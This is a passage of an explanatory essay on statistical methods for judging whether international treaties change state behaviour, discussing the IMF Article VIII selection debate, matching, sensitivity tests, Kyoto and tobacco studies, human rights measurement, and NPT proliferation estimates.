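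Researchers can estimate the effect of something unmeasured by comparing signatories that were likely to sign with those that were not. Suppose one signatory's economy and region gave it a 90 per cent chance of signing, while another signed despite a 10 per cent chance. The second state probably had an unusually strong reason to sign that the data do not record. If states like it also restrict payments less than their economies would suggest, that reason probably also leads them to keep payments open. The model uses such patterns to estimate the correlation between the unmeasured causes of signing and those of restricting payments, but it needs assumptions about how these causes are distributed across states.

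Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories, which was statistically significant, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which was not. She suggests that the difference comes from how the Fund recruits. It can keep out governments with bad records but cannot make governments with good records sign, so some of the latter remain non-signatories.

She then calculated an average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments, first with the equation for non-signatories and then with the equation for signatories. The difference is her estimate of the treaty's effect. In the first year after a state had lifted its restrictions, signing made it 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. After that the effect almost disappeared. She concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect that the standard method attributed to the treaty, depending on the year.

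Von Stein still sees a use for the treaty. The effort needed to qualify for Article VIII, she argues, keeps out governments that would not comply, so markets can infer from a signature that a government is likely to comply. In her view, the Fund's main contribution is to help create the conditions in which governments open their markets, both before and after they sign.

### Where the missing points went

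Simmons and Hopkins hold that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, so they did not dispute that Article VIII screens them. They objected to von Stein's statistics and to her treating evidence of screening as evidence against constraint.

Simmons and Hopkins's most damaging criticism is that one variable in von Stein's first equation predicts membership perfectly. A state can sign only once, so von Stein wanted to explain signing with data from the years up to and including the signature. To do this, she added a variable that equals one in every year after a state has signed and zero otherwise. Every observation with a one is therefore a signatory. Giving the variable a larger weight always improves the fit, so no best estimate exists, although some programs print an answer anyway. Simmons and Hopkins found that the model gave 1,232 observations a chance of signing above 99.9999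 per cent.

The fault particularly affects the correlation of −0.53. If the model treats a state as almost certain to be a signatory, the state's membership is no evidence of its unmeasured reasons for signing, so its later conduct cannot help to estimate the correlation. Von Stein's model used 1,288 observations of signatories. If these include all 1,232 near-certain ones, only 56 others remain, presumably mostly from the year a state signed. States restricted payments least in that year, because the Fund generally did not let them sign while they had restrictions in place. The correlation may therefore largely reflect the Fund's entry rule.

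Simmons and Hopkins also doubted von Stein's assumption that the unmeasured causes follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve). Nobody can check this directly. A selection model depends less on the assumption if it includes a measured factor that affects whether states sign but has no other influence on whether they restrict payments. Von Stein's first equation contained several variables missing from her other two, but she gave no reason to think any of them met this condition.

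Simmons and Hopkins next asked how much of the fall from 27 points to 13 came from correcting for selection, since von Stein had changed several other things at the same time. She used a probit model instead of a logit model, so her model used a slightly different curve to turn inclinations into probabilities. That change alone lowered the estimate for states one year past their last restriction by about four points. To model how the risk of new restrictions changes as years pass without them, she also replaced Simmons's smooth curves with separate indicators for the first two years and a straight-line trend. When Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's indicators into Simmons's original model, without correcting for selection, the estimate fell to 12.4 points, compared with 12.9 in von Stein's full model.

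They also ran von Stein's model twice, once with both correlations fixed at zero and once with both free to vary, so the two versions differ only in the correction for selection.

| Years since last restriction | No correction for selection: effect in points (95% interval) | Correction for selection: effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 (9.5 to 18.3) | 9.8 (5.9 to 14.2) |
| 1 | 16.4 (2.6 to 30.8) | 12.9 (−3.5 to 28.5) |
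| 2 | 2.3 (−4.2 to 9.3) | 1.2 (−5.7 to 8.8) |
| 7 | 1.6 (−1.9 to 5.5) | 1.0 (−2.7 to 4.9) |

In the first two rows of the table, correcting for selection removes between a fifth and a third of the effect, far less than von Stein claimed. The effect also disappears just as quickly without the correction, which undermines her other main finding, that it disappears quickly because selection explains the rest. The more likely reason is that states rarely bring restrictions back after two years without them, so the treaty has little left to prevent.

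Simmons and Hopkins show that von Stein did not establish a large selection bias, but not that the bias is small. The small correction in the right-hand column comes from the estimator they reject as invalid, and if that estimator cannot measure selection properly, a small correction from it is no more trustworthy than a large one.

Even the smaller estimates can look substantial. By one of the lowest, a state one year past its last restriction had a 24 per cent chance of restricting payments again if it had not signed and an 11 per cent chance if it had. This 13-point difference is about half the 27 points Simmons first reported, but it still means signing cut the risk by more than half.

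### Comparing signatories with states like them

Simmons and Hopkins preferred *matching*, or comparing members with non-members that resemble them on measured characteristics. They thought researchers should try to measure political will before declaring it unobservable. They expected a government determined to open its economy to show this in its other policies, so they looked at whether it had freed capital flows, whether it had joined GATT or the World Trade Organization (WTO), and how democratic it was. Countries that had freed capital flows signed Article VIII at about five times the rate of others. The relationship with GATT or WTO membership was weaker and could have been due to chance, and democracy made little difference.

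They divided the data into six-year periods. Each of 66 signatories contributed one period, covering the four years before it signed, the year it signed and the year after. The 1,634 candidates for comparison were all the six-year periods in which a state did not sign and which did not overlap with its own signing period. A country observed for 30 years without signing, such as Algeria in their example, supplied 25 overlapping periods.

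For each period they estimated a *propensity score*, the probability that a state with those measured characteristics would sign. The average score was 0.43 for signatories and 0.02 for candidates, so most candidates were too unlikely to sign to be good comparisons. An ordinary regression would still have used them all.

They then paired each signatory with a period in which the state had restricted payments equally often over the first four years and had a similar propensity score. They found acceptable matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. The number varies because they filled gaps in the economic data in five different ways and repeated the matching each time.

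Before estimating any effect, they checked whether the pairs were alike. They found no significant differences on the 19 characteristics they considered most important, including national income, foreign currency reserves and use of IMF loans. In a stricter check of 37 characteristics, they found between three and ten possible imbalances, depending on the version of the data, and accounted for these in the final regression.

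Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing (95 per cent interval −0.7 to 35.6, which includes zero) and by 24.2 points in the following year (3.9 to 43.1). The second estimate is close to Simmons's original figure, but its interval also contains von Stein's figure of 13 points. With fewer than 50 pairs, the estimates are too imprecise to show which figure was nearer the truth.

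The result also leaves out around a third of the signatories. Matching tended to discard the states most likely to sign, because no similar non-signatory existed. In one version of the data, the average propensity score was 0.33 for matched signatories and 0.43 for all signatories. The estimate therefore describes the signatories that were less likely to sign, which may be the ones that most need a treaty to hold them to their policy.

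Simmons and Hopkins accept that matching assumes no unobserved selection. There is reason to doubt that assumption here, because in the same version of the data, 66 per cent of the matched signatories were still restricting payments in the year before they signed. If a new finance minister then took office, abolished the restrictions and accepted Article VIII within the same year, his country would be paired with one that had the same history but no such minister. Matching on the previous four years cannot detect a change of mind in the fifth, so the analysis would wrongly attribute the effect of the minister's decision to the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins recommend studying the paired countries individually to look for hidden differences, which might well reveal such a minister.

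Matching has given a wrong estimate in a case where the true effect was known. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Alan Gerber and Donald Green tested ways of encouraging 30,000 registered voters in New Haven to vote, and found that telephone calls did not help. Kosuke Imai reanalysed the data with matching and found that calls raised turnout by five percentage points. Gerber and Green then used his technique to compare people who were meant to receive a call but never did with people who were never meant to receive one. Nobody in either group had been called, so the true effect was zero, yet matching produced a statistically significant difference of 5.6 points.

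### Governments that inherited the commitment

A change of government offers a better way to separate the treaty's effect from the preferences that led a country to sign it. If a left-wing government replaces the right-wing one that accepted Article VIII, it is bound by a commitment it might not have made. If the treaty only screens, the new government should behave much like the governments of similar countries that never signed.

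Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, used matching to study such shifts. They found that a move from right to left in a country's executive weakened the treaty's constraining effect but did not remove it. Such a shift resembles the earlier invented example of a government that came to want a bomb only after joining. Compliance did depend partly on what governments wanted, as von Stein had argued, but signatories behaved differently from comparable outsiders even after their preferences had apparently changed.

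However, the party in power is only a rough guide to a government's views on currency controls. Left-wing parties in countries that sign Article VIII may already be friendlier to open markets than left-wing parties elsewhere. The new government also inherits importers and banks that are used to buying foreign currency freely and would oppose new restrictions with or without a treaty. Still, this is a demanding test of the view that Article VIII only screens, because the original reason for signing should have weakened when the new government took office.

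### A more flexible selection model

Braumoeller and colleagues returned to selection models and tried to remove their most fragile assumption. Von Stein's bell curve requires the unmeasured causes of signing and of restricting payments to be related in one particular way. They used *copulas*, functions that describe how two variables move together and allow the link to be stronger at one extreme than at the other. They tried 17 copulas with nine combinations of probability curves and kept the version that fitted best. They also let the correlation change with the number of years before or after a state signed.

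They first tested the approach on simulated data, for which they knew the true effect, and included an unmeasured cause. Matching missed the true effect by 41 to 145 per cent on average, while ordinary selection models missed it by 2 to 14 per cent and the flexible ones by at most 7 per cent. This is a strong argument against relying on matching when something important is missing from the data. But the simulated data also contained a factor that affected the outcome only through the treatment, and Simmons and Hopkins had complained that von Stein could not show she had such a factor.

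On the real data, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points for signatories and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for non-signatories. Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that both sides were right. They take the 5.9 points as evidence of constraint and the 10.5 points as evidence of screening, since the states that stayed out would have had to change their behaviour more.

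The evidence for constraint is more robust than the evidence for screening. When the unmeasured causes were assumed to be uncorrelated, the estimate for signatories was 5.7 points, almost the same as before, but the estimate for non-signatories fell from 10.5 to 5.7, which removed the difference between the groups. The evidence for screening therefore depends on a very imprecise estimate of that correlation, with an average close to zero and an interval from −0.46 to 0.64.

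Their model needs a factor that affects whether a state signs but not whether it restricts payments, and they used the share of other states, worldwide and in the same region, that had already signed. They say this share clearly meets the condition, but Simmons's own findings suggest otherwise. She found that signatories were much more likely to restrict payments when others in their region did so, and explained this by competition for business. A region with many signatories probably also has few restrictions, which could push a government to avoid restrictions too, whether or not it signs.

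Braumoeller and colleagues also contradict the earlier studies. They found that the unmeasured causes of signing made signatories more likely to restrict payments, whereas von Stein had found the opposite. They suggest that governments may lose enthusiasm after signing. When Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model, the estimated effect of signing was larger for the average signatory (14 points) than for the average non-signatory (10 points), while Braumoeller and colleagues found the reverse. In the flexible model, members of the world trade body were less likely to have signed Article VIII, other things being equal, which casts doubt on trade membership as a measure of political will.

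The disagreement over how long the effect lasts is partly a matter of definition. Simmons and von Stein counted the years since a state last restricted payments. Braumoeller and colleagues counted the years since it signed, and found an effect of between 5 and 10 points throughout the first decade. They present this as much more lasting than Simmons's result, but a state in its ninth year as a signatory may be only one year past its last restriction, the point at which the earlier studies found the treaty had most effect.

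Von Stein reported that her 13-point effect was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Simmons and Hopkins write that it could not be distinguished from zero, and when they reran her model, their interval for the effect included zero. Neither calculation deserves much confidence, because the estimator is faulty.

### Liberalising before signing

Both sides agree that many states lifted their currency restrictions before they signed, but they interpret this differently. Von Stein thinks that governments signed because they had already lifted the restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins reply that some may have lifted them in preparation for signing, since a government that plans to stake its reputation on a promise has good reason to make sure first that it can keep it. If such *anticipatory compliance* is common, a study that measures the treaty's effect only from the date of signature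 will understate it.

Von Stein gives four reasons to doubt that the commitment itself changed governments' behaviour. First, if it did, the Fund should use it to persuade governments to lift restrictions, but the Fund usually raises the subject only after they have lifted them. Second, governments protecting a new reputation should not reimpose restrictions, but restrictions became more common again in the years after the signing year. Third, states that eventually signed were less likely to restrict payments than states that never signed, even long before signing. Fourth, if reputation mattered, the treaty should have had a clear effect after the correction for selection, but she found little effect.

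Her last reason depends on whether her estimator is reliable. The long-standing difference between future signatories and other states is good evidence that selection occurred, but it does not explain why restrictions fell so steeply in the last four years before signing. A relapse after signing is a bigger problem for Simmons and Hopkins. It is roughly what one would expect if governments removed restrictions to meet the Fund's entry requirement and reimposed some after signing. But in that case, the prospect of Article VIII status still changed their behavior, at least for a while.

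Simmons and Hopkins also point out that the fall was far smaller among the signatories in their matched pairs. In one version of the data, the share restricting payments fell from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent over the four years before signing. This is weak evidence about signatories in general, because their method kept only those that could be matched with a similar non-signatory. A country that had spent years removing its restrictions in order to sign would have been hard to match with one that had no plan to sign.

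Their matching could not have captured anticipatory compliance in any case. Pairing states with the same record over the four years before signing removes any effect the coming commitment had in those years. Von Stein's calculation and that of Braumoeller and colleagues also compare being a signatory with not being one, so a government that lifts restrictions in preparation for signing counts as a compliant non-signatory. Measuring the effect would require knowing what such a government would have done if Article VIII had not been available to it, which none of these studies can determine.

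## Estimating hidden preferences, and what other treaties show

Neither side in the IMF dispute had a good measure of what governments wanted when they signed. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), the political scientist Yonatan Lupu tried to infer these preferences from the other treaties each government had joined. He borrowed the technique used to place American senators on a left-right scale based on who votes with whom. He treated each treaty as a bill and each government's decision to join as a vote.

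### From a treaty record to a comparison group

Lupu first recorded which states had joined each universal treaty, meaning one open to every state. Regional treaties are less useful because Japan's absence from an African convention, for example, reflects geography rather than Japan's preferences.

He then estimated each state's *ideal point*, its position in a space of policy preferences. A computer program searches for the positions of states and treaties that make the recorded pattern of joining most likely. States with similar records are placed close together. The method does not define what the space represents, so researchers have to interpret it afterwards.

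The logic is easiest to see with a single scale. Suppose a state's ideal point is *x*, joining a treaty would put policy at *y*, and staying out would leave it at *n*. If the state dislikes each outcome in proportion to its squared distance from *x*, the advantage of joining is:

(*x* − *n*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 2(*y* − *n*)(*x* − *c*)

Here *c* is the midpoint between *y* and *n*, and a state located exactly there is indifferent. Other influences also affect the decision, so the model predicts only a probability:

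Probability of joining = *F*(*b*(*x* − *c*))

*F* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and *b* measures how sharply the treaty divides states along the scale. For an invented treaty with *c* = 0, *b* = 2 and a logistic curve for *F*, the chance of joining is 88 per cent for a state at 1.0, 86 per cent for a state at 0.9, and 12 per cent for a state at −1.0.

Lupu used these probabilities to match states. If the state at 1.0 joined and the state at 0.9 did not, they make a good pair, because the treaty appealed to both about equally. The state at −1.0 is a poor comparison for either. Simmons and Hopkins had also matched states on their chance of joining, but estimated it from economic and political characteristics.

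A country's treaty record could reveal intentions that characteristics such as income, trade and level of democracy do not. If two countries are alike in all three, but one government welcomes international commitments and the other distrusts them, their treaty records would differ.

The method works less well when a government's motive is specific to one treaty. A government that wants to go on torturing prisoners may still sign conventions on shipping, patents and endangered species, and its estimated ideal point will then resemble that of a government with no such plans. The method also works less well when preferences change suddenly, as with the reforming finance minister in the earlier example, who inherits his predecessors' treaty record.

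A state's record may also reflect its ratification procedures more than its preferences. The United States signed the UN convention on women's rights in 1980, but the Senate has never approved it. As Simmons noted in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), ratification rules vary between countries, and some scholars expect a state that ratifies under demanding rules to be more committed to the treaty. It is hard to tell from an ideal point whether a government is reluctant or is willing but blocked by its legislature.

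Insincere joining could bias the comparison against a treaty. If some repressive governments sign almost everything to win approval, they will have the same estimated enthusiasm for treaties as governments that intend to comply. The non-members matched with them may be states that respect rights but have legislatures that are slow to ratify. The treaty would then seem to make its members more repressive, even if it had no effect.

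### What Lupu found

Lupu applied the method to three UN human rights treaties. He found that joining the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women improved respect for women's rights, but he found no significant effect for the Convention against Torture or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The result for women's rights is fairly good evidence of constraint, because states that join treaties readily are the most likely to treat women better anyway, and the matching removes much of that difference. But the matching doesn't account for a government's commitment to women's rights in particular. A government elected on a promise of equality might ratify the convention and change the law in the same year, whatever it thought of other treaties.

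The two null results are harder to interpret. They could mean that the treaties changed nothing, or that they helped in some countries and had no effect or did harm in others. In *Best Evidence* (2013), Lupu pursued one explanation for why results differ across treaties, which is that courts can enforce some rights more easily than others.

A court needs evidence to hold a government to a treaty. Torture usually takes place out of sight, the police control the witnesses and the records, and victims may be too frightened to testify. A ban on a newspaper or a public meeting is much harder to hide, and the government may have issued it in writing. Lupu therefore expected independent courts to enforce the Covenant's protections for speech, assembly, association and religion better than its protections against torture and killing.

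His results fitted this expectation. Commitment to the Covenant improved respect for the freedoms on which courts can readily get evidence, but not for rights against physical abuse. If he is right, averaging across all the rights in the Covenant hides a real effect on some of them. The pattern makes selection a less convincing explanation, since a government that joined because it already respected rights would presumably have respected both kinds. But it might have been more willing to stop censoring newspapers than to control its police, so the pattern does not rule out selection.

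### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A researcher who cannot measure a confounder can still calculate how strong it would need to be to overturn a result. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a widely used method of doing this for matched pairs.

In a hypothetical set of 40 matched pairs, one state in each pair violates a rule and the other does not. The violator is the non-member in 28 pairs and the member in 12. If the treaty had no effect and nothing hidden influenced who joined, each pair would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of the non-member being the violator in 28 or more pairs would be less than 1 per cent, and most researchers would conclude that the treaty worked.

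Suppose that within each pair, some hidden attitude makes the better-behaved state *Γ* (gamma) times as likely as the other to be the one that joined. Even if the treaty does nothing, the member will then be the better-behaved state in a proportion *Γ*/(1 + *Γ*) of the pairs, on average. With *Γ* = 1.5 that proportion is 60 per cent, and the chance of 28 or more such favourable pairs rises to about 13 per cent. With *Γ* of only 1.3, the chance is about 6 per cent, still above the usual 5 per cent cut-off for statistical significance.

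A ratio of 1.3 is small for this subject. In the IMF data, countries that had freed capital flows signed Article VIII at about five times the rate of others, and researchers could measure that factor. But the test assumes the worst case, in which the hidden attitude almost perfectly predicts which state in each pair will misbehave. A result that fails the test is therefore fragile, but not necessarily wrong.

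A *placebo test* looks for hidden bias by checking whether a treaty appears to affect something it could not plausibly have changed. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (2018), Stephen Chaudoin, Jude Hays and Raymond Hicks used 94 statistical models from 16 published studies to test whether membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor affected outcomes with little or no theoretical connection to it. If the models dealt properly with selection, about 5 per cent of these tests should have been significant by chance. They found significant effects for 34 per cent of the outcomes.

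Some of these effects could be real if trade makes countries richer and wealth in turn changes almost everything else. The exercise was therefore repeated with the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, which hardly anyone expects to transform its members' societies. The rate of false positives was similarly high.

A false positive rate of 34 per cent makes a significant result much less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a treaty works, and that a study would detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of ineffective treaties produced a significant result, finding one would raise the reader's confidence that the treaty works to 94 per cent. At a rate of 34 per cent, that confidence would rise to only 70 per cent. Few treaty studies will have exactly this error rate, but there is no obvious reason to expect those that rely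 on ordinary controls to do better.

Chaudoin and his colleagues recommend sensitivity tests guided by theory, in which researchers use what they know about why states join a treaty to decide how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be. Such tests are useful, but people who disagree about why states join will also disagree about whether a result has passed.

### Designs that use timing or an outside push

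Some researchers look for what economists call an *instrument*, an event or circumstance that pushed states to join a treaty but did not otherwise affect their conduct. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, uses membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument to study the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Under the protocol, industrial countries accepted limits on greenhouse gases. Countries that joined the court were more likely to accept a Kyoto target, and joining a war crimes court should not otherwise affect a country's emissions.

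The simplest version of the calculation divides the difference in emissions between the court's members and other countries by the difference in their rates of accepting a Kyoto target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of members and 30 per cent of other countries accept a target, and that members' emissions are 4 per cent lower. If the court affects emissions only through Kyoto, accepting a target cuts emissions by 4 per cent divided by 0.5, or 8 per cent. This estimate applies to countries whose decision on Kyoto depended on court membership, and it may not hold for those that would have accepted or refused a target in any case.

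Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto commitment reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making the goods it imports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The treaty thus seems to have changed what its members did at home without reducing the emissions they caused overall.

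Lupu's method gives a reason to doubt Aichele and Felbermayr's instrument. Governments that join the criminal court tend to be those that like joining treaties, and Lupu treats that inclination as a confounder that researchers must remove. Aichele and Felbermayr must assume it has no separate effect on emissions. But a government that favours international cooperation may also favour clean energy, in which case some of the 7 per cent comes from its preferences.

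*Synthetic control* does not need an instrument. The researcher builds an artificial comparison country from a weighted average of outsiders, with weights chosen so that its emissions or other outcome closely match the member's before the treaty. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used the method on Kyoto in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017) and found little evidence that it had reduced emissions. Nada Maamoun used a generalised version in *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019) and estimated that ratifying countries emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without it. These two capable studies of the same treaty reached different results, so the choice of comparison countries and model evidently matters a great deal. The method adjusts for stable differences between countries, including hidden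 ones, but not for a change of policy that led a government to join.

Because states join most treaties in different years, researchers can also compare states that have just joined with those that will join later. Both groups eventually choose to join, so they are more alike than members and states that never join. But the comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend had neither joined. This condition fails for Article VIII, because many future signatories were already lifting their restrictions before they signed.

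Older regressions for staggered entry partly compare late joiners with states that joined earlier, another fault, which Andrew Goodman-Bacon analysed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021). If a treaty improves every member's conduct by two points in each year of membership, a late joiner improves by two points in its first year, but so does the early joiner it is compared with. The estimated effect from that comparison is zero. Newer methods leave out such comparisons, but governments still choose when to join, which can bias the estimates.

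All these designs mainly compare states with different commitments. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a 2019 study by Steven Hoffman and others, instead examined whether smoking changed worldwide once the treaty existed. Earlier research had shown that many of the policies the convention recommends reduce smoking where countries adopt them. But it had not shown that the treaty itself reduced smoking, because governments might have adopted the same policies without it.

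Hoffman and his co-authors used data on cigarette consumption in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. They measured the trend before governments adopted the tobacco convention in 2003 and checked whether consumption later departed from that trend. They found no significant change in the worldwide rate of decline. The result was the same when they moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country.

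The global average combined large differences in opposite directions. Annual consumption was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult lower than forecast from earlier years in high-income and European countries, and more than 500 higher in low- and middle-income and Asian countries. Tobacco companies may have turned to poorer countries as richer ones tightened their rules, much as Kyoto members imported more carbon.

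The worldwide comparison doesn't depend on who joined, so selection into membership cannot distort it. The comparison can also pick up effects on states outside the treaty. Simmons warns that studies of ratification may understate what treaties do, because states that never ratify may adopt the same norms. But a before-and-after design attributes to the treaty the effects of everything else that changed the trend around the same time. If rising incomes in Asia pushed up smoking after 2003, the convention could have prevented a great deal of smoking and still appear useless.

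Although researchers cannot randomise treaty membership, they can randomise what survey respondents are told. The political scientist Michael Tomz ran experiments in which he told some respondents that a policy would violate international law. Simmons reports that those respondents were much more likely to oppose the policy. Selection cannot explain that result, because Tomz decided who received the information. But the result supports only one step in the argument that treaties bind, and Simmons cautions that survey opinions do not translate easily into electoral pressure.

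### When the standard of judgement changes

The discussion so far depends on accurate measures of conduct. Human rights researchers usually measure it with scores that coders assign after reading annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Many studies using these scores found that countries that ratified human rights treaties went on to abuse rights more than countries that did not. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that this puzzling result came from the reports.

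He argues that monitors have become stricter. They have better access to information than they did in the 1980s, and they count more kinds of mistreatment as abuse. The same conduct therefore receives a worse score in a later year. More states also belong to human rights treaties in later years, so the stricter judgements apply mostly to ratifiers.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in both 1985 and 2005, 40 per cent of ratifiers and 50 per cent of non-ratifiers practise torture, but the reports detect only half of the torturing states in 1985 and all of them in 2005.

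| Year | Ratifiers recorded as torturing | Non-ratifiers recorded as torturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| 2005 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Both years | 36 of 100 (36%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Ratifiers have the better record in each year but look worse when the years are combined. Comparing states only within the same year would solve the problem in this example. Comparing each state before and after it ratified would make it worse, because reports are always stricter in the years after ratification.

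Fariss corrected for the change with a statistical model that estimates a government's true respect for rights, a hidden quantity, from several imperfect indicators. The model lets the standard behind the annual reports shift over time but holds fixed the standard behind records of events such as mass killings, which researchers compile and revise long afterwards. With the corrected scores, ratification was associated with greater respect for rights. He reports that this held across various measures and model specifications.

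David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the model in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They argued that it gives heavy weight to rare mass killings and very little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. When they replaced the indicators of these lesser abuses with random numbers, the model still showed human rights improving over time. When they gave all the indicators similar weight, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his approach in a 2019 reply.

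The objection is especially serious for the Convention against Torture, because a score that depends mainly on mass killing is a poor measure of what happens in police cells. But Fariss's basic point still holds. If monitors have become stricter at all, uncorrected scores make a treaty with growing membership look worse than it should. The size of this bias depends on how far standards have moved, which the two sides dispute.

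Even if Fariss's scores are right, the positive association does not show that treaties constrain governments, because governments that respect rights may be more willing to ratify them.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to combine the evidence. In his account for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman, who also led the tobacco study, says his team spent ten years searching 11 databases and reviewing 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and pooled the estimates from 82 of these in a meta-analysis.

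The study found that treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the team thought some environmental and human rights treaties may have done more harm than good, and that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had probably led to a rise in child labour.

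Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation, in which governments adopt the norms of those around them, than through slower legal processes. Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to make the unsuccessful kinds more effective, as Downs and colleagues would have expected. But governments decide which treaties include penalties, and they may include them mainly where they already intend to cooperate. Adding penalties to other treaties might therefore achieve less than the comparison suggests.

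The review reflects current research well, but pooling studies does not remove an error they share. Random errors tend to cancel out as studies accumulate, but if most of the studies underestimate selection, combining them produces a more precise estimate with the same bias.

That bias may run in opposite directions in different policy areas. The IMF recruits Article VIII signatories, and the World Trade Organization negotiates entry, in ways that favour governments that will comply, so simple comparisons make those treaties look more effective than they are. Repressive governments can join human rights treaties with few conditions, and the monitors who judge them have probably grown stricter, both of which make these treaties look worse. Part of the contrast between successful economic treaties and failed human rights treaties could therefore come from who joins and how researchers measure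 conduct. These factors probably do not explain the whole contrast, since trading partners can retaliate against a government that breaks trade rules but rarely have a reason to retaliate over torture.

The claim about child labour calls for particular caution. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, most of them within a few years of its adoption in 1989. That leaves almost no outsiders to compare with members, so estimates have to rely on small differences in timing. If countries also got better at counting working children in the years after they ratified, the data would look the same as if the treaty had increased child labour.

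It is also unclear how well the 82 pooled studies represent the rest. The paper describes them as the higher-quality ones, but in the Nautilus interview *Do international treaties work?*, a member of the team said that only about 82 had reported their results in enough detail to combine. A study can report its results fully and still handle selection badly, so full reporting is only weak evidence that its estimate is right.

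## Statistical estimates of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect

Statistical studies of the NPT disagree about whether its members are less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen earlier studies of the question. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a CSIS essay by Bressler (2021), reports their count.

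Six of the thirteen studies found a clear negative association between membership and proliferation, which is fewer than one might expect. Selection alone should make members look better than outsiders, so most studies should find this association even if the treaty has no effect. The most likely reason so many didn't is that very few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, which makes any difference between the two groups hard to detect. Researchers also disagree about which countries tried and when. The studies are therefore poor evidence about whether the treaty works, since sparse and disputed data could explain the seven weak results and selection could explain the other six.

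### What an ordinary regression can establish

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), a good example of the earlier work, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke sorted the possible causes of proliferation into opportunity, such as technical skill, uranium and money, and willingness, which depends on things like hostile neighbours and the lack of a nuclear-armed ally. Holding these constant, they found that NPT members were less likely than other states to start a weapons programme, but they found no sign that the treaty had deterred proliferation across the international system.

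If their measures are sound, being poorer, less advanced or safer than outsiders does not fully explain why members started fewer programmes. But the regression cannot distinguish between two governments with the same reactors and the same hostile neighbour, even if one has privately decided to build a bomb. That government will probably stay out of the treaty, and the other's restraint will then look like an effect of the treaty.

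Some weapons programmes also predate the treaty. Israel began its programme about a decade before the treaty opened for signature, so staying out cannot have caused the programme, but the programme is a good explanation for staying out. A study that measures whether a state was working on a bomb in a given year, rather than whether it started that year, can count such cases as evidence that the treaty restrains states.

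Some studies, including Jo and Gartzke's, use data that begin in the 1940s. No state could join the NPT before 1968, so the American, Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes all began in non-members. Estimates from such data therefore partly compare the decades before the treaty with the decades after it, which differed in many other ways.

Adding control variables does not always improve an estimate of the treaty's effect. Bressler lists the sharing of sensitive technology among the factors that researchers have linked to proliferation. If the help promised in Article IV brings a country reactors and trained engineers, and these bring it closer to a bomb, then an estimate that holds technical capability constant leaves out this harm while still counting the treaty's benefit.

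Jo and Gartzke's finding about the treaty's total membership is harder to interpret. The total is the same for every country in a given year, so researchers get only one new value each year. Anything else that changed over the same decades, such as the spread of nuclear engineering or the end of the Cold War, could hide an effect or make one appear where none exists.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched sample

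*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2016) uses Lupu's method of matching states on their other treaty commitments to compare members with outsiders that had been about equally inclined to join.

They used the membership records of about 280 universal treaties to estimate how likely each state was to join the NPT in each year from 1970 to 2000. They then matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the NPT with country-years outside it that were closely similar on this probability and on other variables. The matched sample leaves out members so keen on treaties that no non-member resembled them.

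They then ran regressions on the matched sample to estimate how membership affected whether a country pursued or acquired nuclear weapons in a given year. Members were significantly less likely to do either. The estimated chance of pursuit in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If the treaty caused the whole difference, membership cut the chance of pursuit by 83 per cent.

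The estimate for pursuit is more informative than the one for acquisition. On the usual reading of the record, no member acquired a nuclear weapon between 1970 and 2000, so an ordinary logistic regression cannot produce a finite estimate of the treaty's effect on acquisition. Simmons and Hopkins found the same problem in von Stein's model. Some techniques do produce a finite estimate, but its size depends heavily on the technique.

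### What the two percentages measure

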